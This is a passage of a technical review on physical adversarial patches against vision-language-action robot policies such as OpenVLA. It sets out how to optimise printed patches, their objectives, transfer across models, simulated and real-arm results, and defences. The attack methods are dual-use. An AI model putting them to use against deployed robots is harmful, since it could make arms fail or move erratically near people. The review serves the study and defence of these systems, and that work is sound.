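# Physical adversarial attacks on vision-language-action robot policies, and how well they hold up outside controlled tests

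## How camera images become robot motion, and where a physical attack enters

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or typed instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs robot movements. It is a type of visuomotor policy, which is any model that maps camera images to robot actions, with or without language. A VLA handles perception, planning and control in one network, while conventional robots use separate modules for these tasks. Engineers usually make a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

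A small, deliberate change to an image can make a neural network produce a wrong output. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. In a physical attack, the attacker makes this change in the scene or at the camera, without touching the robot's software. The attacker may put a printed patch on the table, give an object a special texture, change the lighting or interfere with the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), for instance, proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera, without changing any object in the scene.

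All of these attacks reach the robot through the image encoder, the first stage of the network. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes it as the main entry point for adversarial images. Whether such an image causes a wrong movement depends on how the later stages process it and on the robot's next few camera frames.

### One control step

OpenVLA is a convenient example because its weights and code are public and it was the target of one of the earliest patch attacks on a VLA. It has seven billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a control step that begins with a single 224-by-224-pixel camera image and the text of the instruction. The model has no memory of earlier frames; *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives its history length as one.

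Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, process the picture separately. Each divides it into a grid of 256 squares, about 14 pixels on a side, and turns every square into a list of numbers. The model joins the two lists for each square, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model, Llama 2, takes in the image features and the instruction and outputs seven tokens, one after another. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its orientation, and the last opens or closes it. A printed patch that fills a twentieth of the frame is about 50 pixels on a side and covers roughly a dozen of the 256 squares, while the rest still show the true scene.

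Language models output words from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA has to express movements as words. For each of the seven values in a movement, its developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data and divided it into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme movements from stretching the range and making every bin coarser. The developers then replaced the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary with the bin numbers. At run time, software converts the bin numbers back into a movement and sends it to the arm.

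This design turns robot control into a series of classification problems, so methods for attacking image classifiers work on it with little change. The bins give the robot some protection, because an attack that moves a token to the next bin barely changes the arm's motion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) put the difference between neighbouring bins at about 0.007 in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. To have a larger effect, an attacker has to move the prediction across many bins or flip the gripper, which has only two states.

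OpenVLA runs at about six steps a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, which is too slow for fine two-handed work. Many newer policies output continuous numbers instead of bins, and output several future steps at once, called an action chunk. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, rebuilt OpenVLA in this way. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, computes the whole chunk in one pass and is trained to minimise the average absolute difference between its numbers and the demonstrator's. With eight-step chunks, it produced actions 26 times as fast as the original on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of table-top tasks, and average success rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. Other policies use diffusion or flow matching, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several passes; *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes a recent open-source example. An attack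 on continuous outputs doesn't have to move an action from one bin to another, but it still has to shift the numbers far enough to meaningfully change the robot's motion.

### What the loop does with an error

After each movement, or each chunk of movements, the camera takes a new picture and the policy runs again. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A wrong action changes the next input, which can make the error worse or give the policy a chance to recover.

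A toy model shows how much depends on the rate of recovery. Suppose a patch adds the same small displacement b at every step, and the policy, whose next image shows the arm out of place, removes a fraction k of the accumulated error e each time:

e(t + 1) = (1 − k) · e(t) + b

With k = 0 the error grows linearly, so b = 2 millimetres a step becomes 10 centimetres after 50 steps. With k = 0.2 the error levels off at b/k, or 1 centimetre, and the robot may well complete its task. If k is negative, because the policy responds to an unfamiliar view by moving further off course, the error grows exponentially.

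There is some evidence both that robots correct their errors and that errors compound. *OpenVLA* reports that the robot sometimes recovered from mistakes such as an insecure grasp, though this is a qualitative observation from trials without an attack. Wang and colleagues say that errors in one dimension of the action tend to spread and grow during a rollout (one complete attempt at a task), and Li and colleagues list compounding error among the features that distinguish VLA safety from that of text-only models. One reason to expect compounding is that most VLAs learn by copying expert demonstrations, which contain few images of an arm far off its path, so correction probably weakens as the error grows. Unlike a passing glitch, a patch that stays in view also appears in the images the policy needs to correct its errors.

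Some policies predict a chunk of several actions from each image. On LIBERO, Kim and colleagues had the robot execute all eight steps of a chunk before taking in a new image, and found that this improved both speed and success. A frame that fools such a policy commits the arm to eight wrong steps, but the attacker has fewer frames to fool. Their two-armed robot used 25-step chunks and a controller running at 25 steps a second, so each chunk lasted one second.

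The camera's position also affects how a patch appears in the image. A third-person camera is placed beside or above the workspace, with the table, the objects and the arm in view. If the camera and the patch both stay still, the patch keeps the same position, size and angle in the image for the whole rollout, except when the arm blocks it. A wrist camera is mounted on the gripper and mainly captures what is in front of it. The same patch changes size, angle and position in the wrist camera's image as the arm moves, and may leave the frame.

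The original OpenVLA takes one third-person image. OpenVLA-OFT accepts several views and passes their features to the language model together, so an attacker who spoils one view leaves the others intact. But more cameras do not guarantee more robustness. Kim and colleagues found that policies with several views on the two-armed robot could rely on chance patterns in the images and neglect the instruction, so they added a component to strengthen the influence of language.

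### Designing a patch

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image that an attacker optimises to change a model's output. While designing it, the attacker simulates its presence in the scene by pasting it into pictures:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · T(p)

Here x is the original image and p is the patch. T is a transformation that moves, turns, scales or recolours the patch, and M is a mask the size of the image, with ones where the transformed patch lands and zeros elsewhere. The first term keeps the original pixels outside the patch, and the second fills in the patch. The model receives the result, x′. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) expressed the same operation as a function that applies a patch to an image at a given place. Because the patch replaces the pixels under it, it can be as vivid as the attacker likes, whereas many earlier attacks kept every pixel close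 to its original value.

A patch optimised for one image at one angle tends to stop working when the camera moves. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Brown and colleagues' version for patches, written with the pasting equation, is:

p̂ = arg max over p of E [ log P(ŷ | x′) ]

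P(ŷ | x′) is the probability the model assigns to ŷ, the output the attacker wants, when it receives the pasted image x′. The logarithm makes this probability easier to optimise. E is the expectation, or average, over images x from a training set and transformations T from a range the attacker chooses, including the patch's location. The arg max gives p̂, the patch with the highest average. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, meaning one fixed pattern should work against many backgrounds. To attack a robot policy, the attacker replaces log P with a score for the robot's action, such as its distance from the correct movement or its closeness to a chosen wrong one.

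Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the computer estimates it from a handful of images and transformations. It pastes in the patch, runs the model and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of the patch to raise the score. It then changes the patch slightly and repeats the process with a new sample. Athalye and colleagues extended the method to solid objects by treating the rendering of a textured 3D shape as the transformation. They also subtracted a penalty for visible difference from the original object, which later patch attacks usually omit.

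The chosen range of transformations limits how robust the result can be. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, brightness from half to double, and up to 30% variation in each colour channel, but they varied camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 in their renderer's units. They note that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally requires a more conspicuous change.

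#### Perspective and colour

Two corrections bring the simulated patch closer to what a camera will record. The first concerns shape. A square sheet seen at an angle appears as an irregular four-sided figure, with the far edge shorter than the near one. For a flat patch and a camera without lens distortion, a planar homography describes this exactly. It sends a point (u, v) on the patch to a point (u′, v′) in the image:

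u′ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)
v′ = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)

Each matched pair of points gives two equations, so the four corners of the sheet are enough to find the eight numbers. Setting h₇ and h₈ to zero leaves an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, scale and shear the sheet but cannot make its far edge shorter than its near edge. The random shear and rotation that Wang and colleagues used against OpenVLA are affine. A homography does not work for a curled sheet or a curved object, so an attacker needs a 3D model for those.

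Colour calibration is the second correction. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera and the room's light shift the colours again. An attacker can print a chart of known colours, photograph it, fit a function from the digital values to the photographed ones, and apply that function to the patch during optimisation. Some attacks use cruder substitutes. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) added a penalty that falls to zero when the printer can produce every colour in the pattern. Athalye and colleagues, who found that colours varied from one print to the next, included random colour errors in their transformations. Calibration complements EOT because it estimates the typical distortion, while EOT covers the variation around it.

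#### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in EOT requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to those weights, which are public for OpenVLA. In black-box transfer, the target's weights are secret, so the attacker builds the patch on another model, the surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a patch transfers between image classifiers by training one on four models and trying it on a fifth. The patch did far better than a plain picture of a toaster, the object it was meant to imitate, although it had to be larger than a white-box patch aimed at a single image. They also printed the patch and showed it to a phone application they had not attacked directly. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

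### Levels of test and kinds of success

Experiments on physical attacks differ in how much of the physical world they include.

| Level | Where the patch or altered object exists | What can still go wrong in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Digital overlay | Only in the image, where software pastes it after the camera or simulator has produced the picture | Perspective, shadows, the arm covering the patch, printing and sensor noise, unless the software imitates them |
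| Rendered test | In the simulated 3D scene, which the simulator draws with the patch in it | Real printing, real light and real cameras |
| Bench test | On paper or on a real object, in front of a physical robot in a laboratory the researchers control | Camera positions, lighting and clutter that the researchers did not choose |
| Field test | In a working environment that the researchers have not arranged for the attack | Conditions at other sites and on other days |

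An experiment on a physical robot is still a digital overlay, not a bench test, if software pastes the patch into the camera feed. Some overlays use only recorded frames, so the policy's wrong action never changes the next frame. These experiments measure single-step error, but not whether errors compound or the policy recovers.

Results also depend on what counts as success for the attacker. The failure rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot does not complete the instructed task. A targeted attack succeeds only when the robot takes a particular wrong action or acts on a particular wrong object chosen by the attacker. Causing any failure is much easier, because almost any large enough disturbance will spoil a grasp. The gap appears even in image classification, where an adversarial sticker made Eykholt and colleagues' classifier mislabel a coffee mug in every picture but produced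 the intended label, "cash machine", in 71.4% of them. Papers use "attack success rate" for both kinds of result, so the number means little without its definition.

A failure rate under attack also needs a baseline. The fine-tuned OpenVLA that reached 76.5% on LIBERO failed in nearly a quarter of its rollouts without any attack. A bright sheet of paper may also distract a policy or hide something it needs to see, whatever the pattern on it. A control patch, an ordinary or random pattern of the same size in the same place, separates the effect of the optimisation from the effect of the paper. When calculating their attack's success rate, Eykholt and colleagues similarly counted an image only if the classifier had correctly labelled the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle.

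### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Researchers first disagreed over distance, angle and testing in work on road signs. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them roughly head-on with a phone, and found that classifiers still mislabelled many of them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from many distances, and that the attack would work at only a few of them. They made adversarial stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one of these, the iterative method, the YOLO detector found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, against 65% of clean ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

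The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. The detector missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few correct detections to disrupt, and none of the three methods was designed to make the pattern robust to distance. One attack, made against a traffic-sign classifier, had a stronger effect from further away, probably because its pattern was coarser. But Lu and colleagues were right to ask whether anyone could build a pattern that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

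Athalye and colleagues responded with EOT later the same month. Their best-known object was a 3D-printed turtle with a texture optimised to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. The classifier labelled an unaltered turtle and baseball correctly every time, so the optimised texture was responsible for the errors. These tests covered only classifiers and small objects photographed from a narrow range of distances.

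Eykholt and colleagues optimised their patterns over real photographs of road signs as well as synthetic transformations, and confined the changes to a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. One sticker design caused a stop sign to be classified as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, between 5 and 40 feet away; a second design succeeded at two-thirds of them. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour while recording on a phone, and the first design succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. They called this a field test, but it does not meet the stricter definition in the table because no working vehicle system processed the video. The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand and gave the crop to a classifier they had trained.

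The next dispute was over that crop. A classifier labels an image that has already been cropped, while a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene and draws an imprecise box around it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two off-the-shelf detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' own images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed most of the variation in scale and angle that Eykholt and colleagues claimed their attack could survive. A later check by Eykholt and colleagues with looser, partly random crops supports a milder version of this criticism. Targeted success fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, though the classifiers rarely or never gave the true label.

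Two months later, members of the sceptical group fooled a detector themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took videos of a camera approaching stop signs, matched the eight corners of the sign in each frame, scaled the pattern to the brightness of the scene, and optimised one pattern across all the training frames. This resembles EOT, with real footage supplying the transformations. All three patterns worked reliably when software mapped them into video. When printed and stuck to a real sign, two of them fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which had the most extreme colours and shapes, did better, though the researchers acknowledged that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign might have helped. Eykholt's group reported an attack on YOLO the same month, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, records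 a further extension of EOT to the other detector, Faster R-CNN.

By 2018, it was hard to deny that physical adversarial examples could survive a change of view, but how often they did depended on the target system and the range of views. Researchers later tested whole working systems by trying road-sign attacks on commercial vehicles. Like detectors, VLA policies take in the full frame rather than an image cropped around the patch. A robot arm with a fixed third-person camera is in one respect an easier target than a moving car, because the distance to the patch barely changes during a task. With a wrist camera, changing distance is again a problem for the attacker.

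## A printed patch against an OpenVLA arm

Wang and colleagues released their attack on OpenVLA in November 2024 and presented it in October 2025 at ICCV, a major computer-vision conference. The white-box attack uses a colourful square that covers 5% of the camera image. Nearly all of their evidence comes from the LIBERO simulator, where the best patches made the robot fail in every rollout. They also tested a patch on a real arm, and the arm failed in about 43% of trials.

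### Three ways to corrupt a movement

Attacks on image classifiers usually try to make the model choose any wrong class. Against OpenVLA, such an attack can succeed by pushing a prediction into the next bin, which barely changes the robot's movement. If one step could move the gripper within a 5-centimetre range, for example, neighbouring bins would be only 0.2 millimetres apart, and the robot would still grasp the object. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote objectives based on how far the robot moves, its direction, or a target value for the movement.

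The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) tries to push an action value as far as possible from the correct one. If the correct value y lies between y_min and y_max, the largest possible error is the distance to the farther bound:

d_max = max( |y − y_min| , |y − y_max| )

Dividing the actual error by this maximum, and averaging over the values under attack, gives the normalised action discrepancy, or NAD:

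NAD = average of |y_adv − y| / d_max

Here y_adv is the model's output with the patch in view. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The farther bound is −1, so d_max is 1.2. A patch that changes the output to −0.4 has a NAD of 0.6/1.2, or 50%. A shift of one bin has a NAD of about 0.6%.

The robot acts on the bin with the highest probability. That choice changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for optimising the patch. UADA instead uses the probability-weighted average of the bin numbers, which changes smoothly with the patch's pixels. However, this average can change without affecting the robot's movement if some probability shifts to distant bins but the correct bin remains the most likely.

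The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) works on the first three action values, which together set the gripper's direction of travel. It looks for a patch that minimises:

α · cos(a_adv, a) + β / ‖a_adv − a‖

In this formula, a is the correct movement and a_adv is the movement under attack. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the first term favours sending the gripper backwards. Even a tiny backward step would fully satisfy that term, but the second term favours a large error because it shrinks as the two movements grow further apart. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues compared four pairs of weights and found that the failure rate varied only from 86.5% to 93.4%. It was highest with α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, which puts most of the weight on direction.

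In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA), the attacker picks a number for one or more of the seven action values and trains the patch to make OpenVLA predict it. The main tests used zero, which is meant to stop the arm from moving along or turning about the chosen axis. TMA is targeted only in a narrow sense, because the attacker chooses action values but not which object the robot picks up. The headline results for TMA are failure rates, although Wang and colleagues separately measured how close the outputs came to the chosen number.

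All three attacks start with a patch of random pixels and update it 50 times on each of 2,000 batches of six recorded images. They use the same narrow form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which randomly shears and rotates the patch. The limits are about 0.2 for the shear factor and 30 degrees for the rotation, and the transformation formula has no terms for brightness, colour or distance.

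### Results in the simulator

For their simulated tests, Wang and colleagues used four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on one of LIBERO's four suites. Each suite has ten tasks, and the robot attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 500 rollouts per suite. A rollout counted as a failure if it took longer than the longest demonstration in that suite's training data, so a robot that recovered from the patch too slowly also failed.

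The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites. The attacks on position target all three position values at once.

| Condition | Patch trained on LIBERO-Long | Patch trained on BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary untargeted attack on position | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA on position | 100% | 100% |
| UPA on position | 89.7% | 70.7% |
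| TMA, position values set to zero | 100% | 86.6% |

The random-noise control raised the average failure rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 76.5 for UADA, so distraction alone accounts for very little of the effect. Noise made almost no difference on the Goal suite, but on the Spatial suite, where the robot has to find an object by its position, it nearly doubled the failure rate, from 15.3% to 28.8%.

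The ordinary untargeted attack, which treats every wrong bin alike, did almost as well as UADA when Wang and colleagues trained the patches in LIBERO. Neighbouring bins were evidently less of a problem in practice than in theory, since the ordinary attack shifted the first position value by an average of at least 18 bins (a NAD of 14.1%). But when they trained the patches on BridgeData V2 and tested them in LIBERO, UADA made the robot fail in every rollout, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary attack. UPA caused fewer failures than the ordinary attack in both settings, so reversing the direction of travel brought no benefit by this measure.

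UADA also did not push the actions close to their bounds. Its NAD was 21.0% on the first position value alone and 17.9% on all three, yet the robot failed in nearly every rollout. An error of about a fifth of the possible maximum is evidently enough to ruin a task if the patch keeps causing it step after step.

Wang and colleagues overlaid the patch digitally in these tests, at a fixed position chosen for each suite so that it hid neither the robot nor the objects. This sensibly ruled out failures caused by covering something important. But they also left the patch untransformed to make the tests easier to reproduce, so it was always upright and square to the camera. The random rotations and shears in training may have made the patch more robust, but these tests couldn't show whether they did.

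Another group, Wang, Xu and Li (2026), reproduced the main simulated result in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They trained patches only on the Spatial suite and tested them on all four suites. OpenVLA's success rate was 0% on every suite under UADA and 1% to 10% under UPA. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one group's patches or on training with LIBERO-Long, though both groups used the same simulator and the same family of models.

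The attack depends on how OpenVLA represents actions. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that UADA works because the bin numbers are in order, so a larger difference between tokens means a larger difference in movement. Wang, Xu and Li could not apply UADA, UPA or TMA directly to π0, a policy that produces continuous action chunks by flow matching. An attacker could probably rewrite the objectives for continuous numbers, since distance and direction don't require bins, but that would be a new attack that needs its own tests.

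### The "physical" setting

In the right-hand column of the table, which Wang and colleagues call the "Physical" setting, "Physical" refers to the source of the training images. They trained those patches on the original OpenVLA model with images from BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 real robot trajectories. They then pasted the patches into LIBERO and measured failures there, without using a printer, camera or real arm. Their project page also lists the videos for this setting under the four LIBERO suites and puts the clips of the real robot under a separate heading.

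The 100% failure rate for UADA in this column therefore shows that the patch transferred from photographs of real kitchens and tables to simulated scenes, and from the original OpenVLA to versions that had been trained further. This matters because an attacker may be able to download the public model but not the version that a company has fine-tuned for its own robot. Transfer was much weaker to LLaRA, a VLA with a different design. None of the patches in the supplement raised its failure rate on the easiest tasks above 16.3%, from a baseline of 10.0%.

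### The trial on a UR10e

The real-world test used a Universal Robots UR10e, an industrial arm, with a two-fingered gripper and a single fixed webcam looking over the robot's shoulder. Wang and colleagues report 100 trials with a patch made by UADA and an attack success rate "exceeding 43%". An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task. They did not adapt the patch further for the real world.

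This was a bench test by the definitions in the previous section, and it is the only part of the paper that tests the attack through a real camera. It shows that a patch designed on recorded images can disrupt a working arm. How often it does so is much less certain, mainly because the paper reports no failure rate for repeat attempts without the patch. According to the supplement, Wang and colleagues considered only tasks that the robot completed successfully, and then introduced the patch. This avoids blaming the patch for tasks that the robot could never do, but a robot that has completed a task once may fail the next time with nothing changed. If it would have failed in 15% of repeat attempts anyway, the patch would account for only 28 of the 43 percentage points.

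It also doesn't report a printed control patch. In simulation, the random-noise control had only a small effect on average, so distraction probably doesn't explain all of the failures on the real arm. But OpenVLA may be more easily disturbed on a UR10e than in a simulator that matches its training data. Later researchers have been more careful about controls, at least in simulation. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), for example, success was much lower with the optimised patches than with random or blank ones, and the researchers calculated each patch's effect relative to the random one.

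The number of tasks is unclear. The main text describes 100 trials across three tasks: grasping, placement and manipulation. The supplement lists four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl, and turning a pot upright. Most likely, the three are categories and the four are individual instructions. The paper doesn't break down the results by task, so the patch could have produced the same average by nearly always preventing one task and rarely affecting another. It is also unclear whether all 100 trials included the patch. If they did, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

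Wang and colleagues note that the 43% failure rate on the real arm is lower than the 100% in simulation. Printing and lighting probably contributed to the difference, since the training procedure made no allowance for colour or brightness. But the robot, the tasks, the camera position and the method of selecting trials also changed, so the comparison does not show how much. To measure the effect of printing, an experimenter would have to run the same arm on the same tasks twice, once with the patch pasted into the webcam feed and once with the printed patch on the table.

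Wang and colleagues' strongest warning is that the erratic movements they saw during successful attacks could endanger people nearby. The failure rate is weak evidence for this, because a violent swing and a harmless missed grasp both count as failures. Measuring speed, force or collisions would have tested the claim more directly.

### When the attacked axis doesn't matter

A TMA patch can change an action without stopping the task, depending on which action value it targets. Wang and colleagues set each of the seven values to zero in turn. With patches trained in LIBERO, zeroing any one of the three position values produced average failure rates above 99%. Zeroing the fourth value, which rotates the gripper about the x-axis, produced an average failure rate of 67.6%. On the Object suite, that rate was 37.4%, compared with 11.6% without a patch.

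Wang and colleagues explain that this rotation is often unnecessary. The gripper may not need to turn about the x-axis to pick up a bowl from above, for example. The correct value is then already close to zero, so a patch that forces it to zero changes nothing. Their supplement shows a rollout in which the robot picks up a black bowl despite the patch.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The black-bowl task comes from the Spatial suite, where the same attack caused failures in 94.0% of rollouts. If the rotation is redundant there, something else must have made the robot fail. The patch probably disturbed other action values too, since the objective doesn't penalize changes to them. If so, the attack affects more than the axis it targets, and a high failure rate is poor evidence that the attacker controlled the chosen value.

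A second experiment in the supplement supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues tried to force the first position value to 0.5, −0.5, 1.0 or −1.0 instead of zero. The extreme targets called for larger movements but caused fewer failures than the moderate ones, and the outputs also missed them by more. With patches trained in LIBERO, the failure rate was 87.8% for a target of −0.5 and 74.2% for −1.0. It may be harder to find one fixed pattern that drives the output to its limit across many different images.

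### Patches that resemble robot joints

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of the finished patches resembled the joints of a robot arm, although nothing in the objective specified this. They suggested that VLAs often learn from a single type of robot seen from a limited range of camera positions, and so rely heavily on that robot's appearance. Optimising the pixels for the strongest effect would then produce something like a joint. At the time, this was a hypothesis based on how the patches looked.

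Two years later, Wang, Xu and Li tested a version of it by examining the image features inside the model. They used clean images to find the typical features of squares containing the robot and of squares containing background. They then scored every square of an attacked image by how much closer its features were to the robot's than to the background's. With a UADA patch in the image, the squares under the patch had strongly robot-like features, which they call a "phantom robot". Most of the rest of the picture changed little.

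This would explain why one patch can disrupt many tasks. The objects and instructions vary from one task to the next, but the policy always has to locate its own arm. If so, the patch may be less effective against a policy trained on many kinds of arm, because it imitates only one. The measurement shows that robot-like features accompany the attack, but not that they cause all of the wrong actions.

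### Image filters and newer defences

Wang and colleagues also tested four simple filters that process each camera image before it reaches the model and require no retraining. The settings come from their supplement.

| Filter | What it does to the image | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | Quality from 50 down to 10 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Reduces the number of shades in each colour channel | From 6 bits (64 shades) to 3 bits (8 shades) |
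| Median blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | Squares from 3 to 9 pixels wide |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random variation to every pixel | Standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.1 |

They measured the failure rate with and without a patch for each filter, and concluded that the attack evaded most of these defences. They published the results as graphs, without giving numbers in the text, and did not discuss how much each filter harmed the robot's clean performance. An engineer would want to know this too, since a filter that stops the patch is useless if it also stops the robot from seeing the carrot.

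The trade-off is likely to be poor. Researchers developed these filters against faint changes spread across a whole image, which a little blur or compression can wipe out. A patch is vivid and about 50 pixels wide, so its main shapes and colours should survive most of the settings. The stronger settings also remove information that the robot needs. In a 224-pixel image, a 9-pixel median blur can erase a thin handle or the edge of a gripper finger, and with only 8 shades per channel, an object may blend into the table. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) likewise reports that JPEG compression and Gaussian blur gave only limited protection against patches on VLAs. An attacker who knew about a filter could also train the patch with that filter applied, which would probably weaken the defence further.

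Wang, Xu and Li built a more promising defence, which checks the arm's apparent position against the angles reported by sensors in its joints. A patch on the table can't alter those readings. The software uses the joint angles and the camera's calibrated position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It compares that region with the places where the model's features look robot-like, and raises an alarm if the two are too far apart. It then hides the most suspicious squares from the image encoders. When the researchers designed new patches to evade the check, the patches became less effective as attacks. The method needs an accurately calibrated camera and trustworthy joint readings, which a laboratory arm usually has.

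Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, also use the arm's geometry, but combine it with the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image most influence its processing. Their software looks for a region outside the arm that keeps attracting attention, tries several local edits there, and keeps one that reduces the attention without making the model less certain of its next action. Under UADA, this raised OpenVLA's success rate in LIBERO from 0% to 52.92%, compared with 40.83% for their sped-up version of PAD, an earlier patch-removal method. The defence took 549 milliseconds per control step on average, which allows fewer than two steps a second instead of OpenVLA's usual six or so.

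## Patches that transfer between models in simulation

Wang and colleagues' patches disrupted fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA but had little effect on LLaRA. In other simulated tests, patches have transferred fairly well among models related to OpenVLA and poorly to π0, a flow-matching policy, although π0 fails almost completely when the attacker has its weights.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, shortly before Wang and colleagues released their attack. They tested LLaRA on 14 simulated table-top tasks, using patches made with four levels of attacker access (one white-box, one grey-box and two black-box). For black-box attacks, they proposed making the patch with a publicly available image-and-text model of the kind that developers turn into VLAs.

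Averaged over the tasks, LLaRA failed in 14.0% of attempts without an attack and in about 94% with white-box patches. At the other three levels, the average failure rate was only about 17% to 21%, whereas simply blurring the image raised it to 60.8%. Cheng and colleagues concluded that patches transfer to VLAs and that the strength of the transfer depends on the surrogate, but the transferred patches had little effect on LLaRA.

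### Targeting features that models share

Wang and colleagues optimised their patches to change OpenVLA's actions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) describes UPA-RFAS, an attack designed for black-box transfer. It targets an earlier stage of the network, where the model extracts features from the image. Two VLAs may represent actions differently but still extract similar features, so a patch that disrupts one model's features may disrupt the other's. UPA-RFAS is distinct from the position-aware UPA in the previous section, and its authors are a different group from Lu and Sibai, who took part in the road-sign dispute.

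The main part of the objective pushes the surrogate's image features away from their normal values. If z stands for the features of a clean image and z̃ for those of the same image with the patch, the attacker maximises:

‖z̃ − z‖₁ + λ · L_con

The first term adds up the absolute changes in all the features. The second is a contrastive term, which compares the images in a batch:

L_con = − average over i of log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ)/τ) ]

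Here sim is the cosine similarity between two sets of features, and τ controls how sharply L_con responds to differences. L_con grows when a clean image becomes less similar to its own patched version, relative to the patched versions of other images. The first term mainly affects how far the features move, and the contrastive term affects the direction in which they move.

Lu and colleagues also made the surrogate harder to fool while training the patch. Before each round of patch updates, they add a faint pattern to the image, changing each pixel by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels, and adjust it over eight steps to counteract the patch. They then optimise the patch against the altered images. The idea comes from image classification, where attacks built on robustly trained models tend to transfer better. Robustly training a full VLA would have required too much computation.

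Another term draws the model's attention towards the patch. It uses the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most strongly to the clean image. It rewards increases in their attention to the squares the patch covers, penalises increases elsewhere, and requires the patch's gain to exceed the largest gain of any other square by a fixed margin.

The last term creates a mismatch between the patch and the instruction. The software averages the features of the squares under the patch to get a vector v, and maximises:

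α · log Σₖ exp(v · pₖ/τ) − β · v · t

The vectors pₖ represent general words such as "put", "open" and "left", and t represents the current instruction. The first part makes the patch resemble at least one of the general words, while the second makes it less similar to the instruction. The attack as a whole is still untargeted.

#### Which parts matter

Lu and colleagues removed parts of their attack to measure how much each contributed, then tested the resulting patches on OpenVLA-OFT. The robot's success rate was 61.5% under the full attack, 70.75% with only the contrastive term removed, and 85.75% with both feature terms removed. The last figure is about the same as under Wang and colleagues' best patch. The attack therefore depends mainly on disrupting image features.

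The evidence for the other parts is weak. Removing the attention term, the instruction mismatch or the faint pattern raised task success by only 0.75 to 2 percentage points, while the sampling error on each 400-rollout average is about 5 points in either direction. Strangely, the attack was less effective when the mismatch term used only one type of general word than when the whole term was removed. Task success was 71.25% with action words alone and 75.0% with direction words alone, compared with 63.5% without the term. Either a poor choice of words weakens the attack, or its strength varies considerably from one optimisation run to another.

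### The linear-alignment assumption

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for transfer. They assume that a linear map, a matrix A, approximately converts the surrogate's features into the target's:

f_target(x) = f_surrogate(x) · A + e(x)

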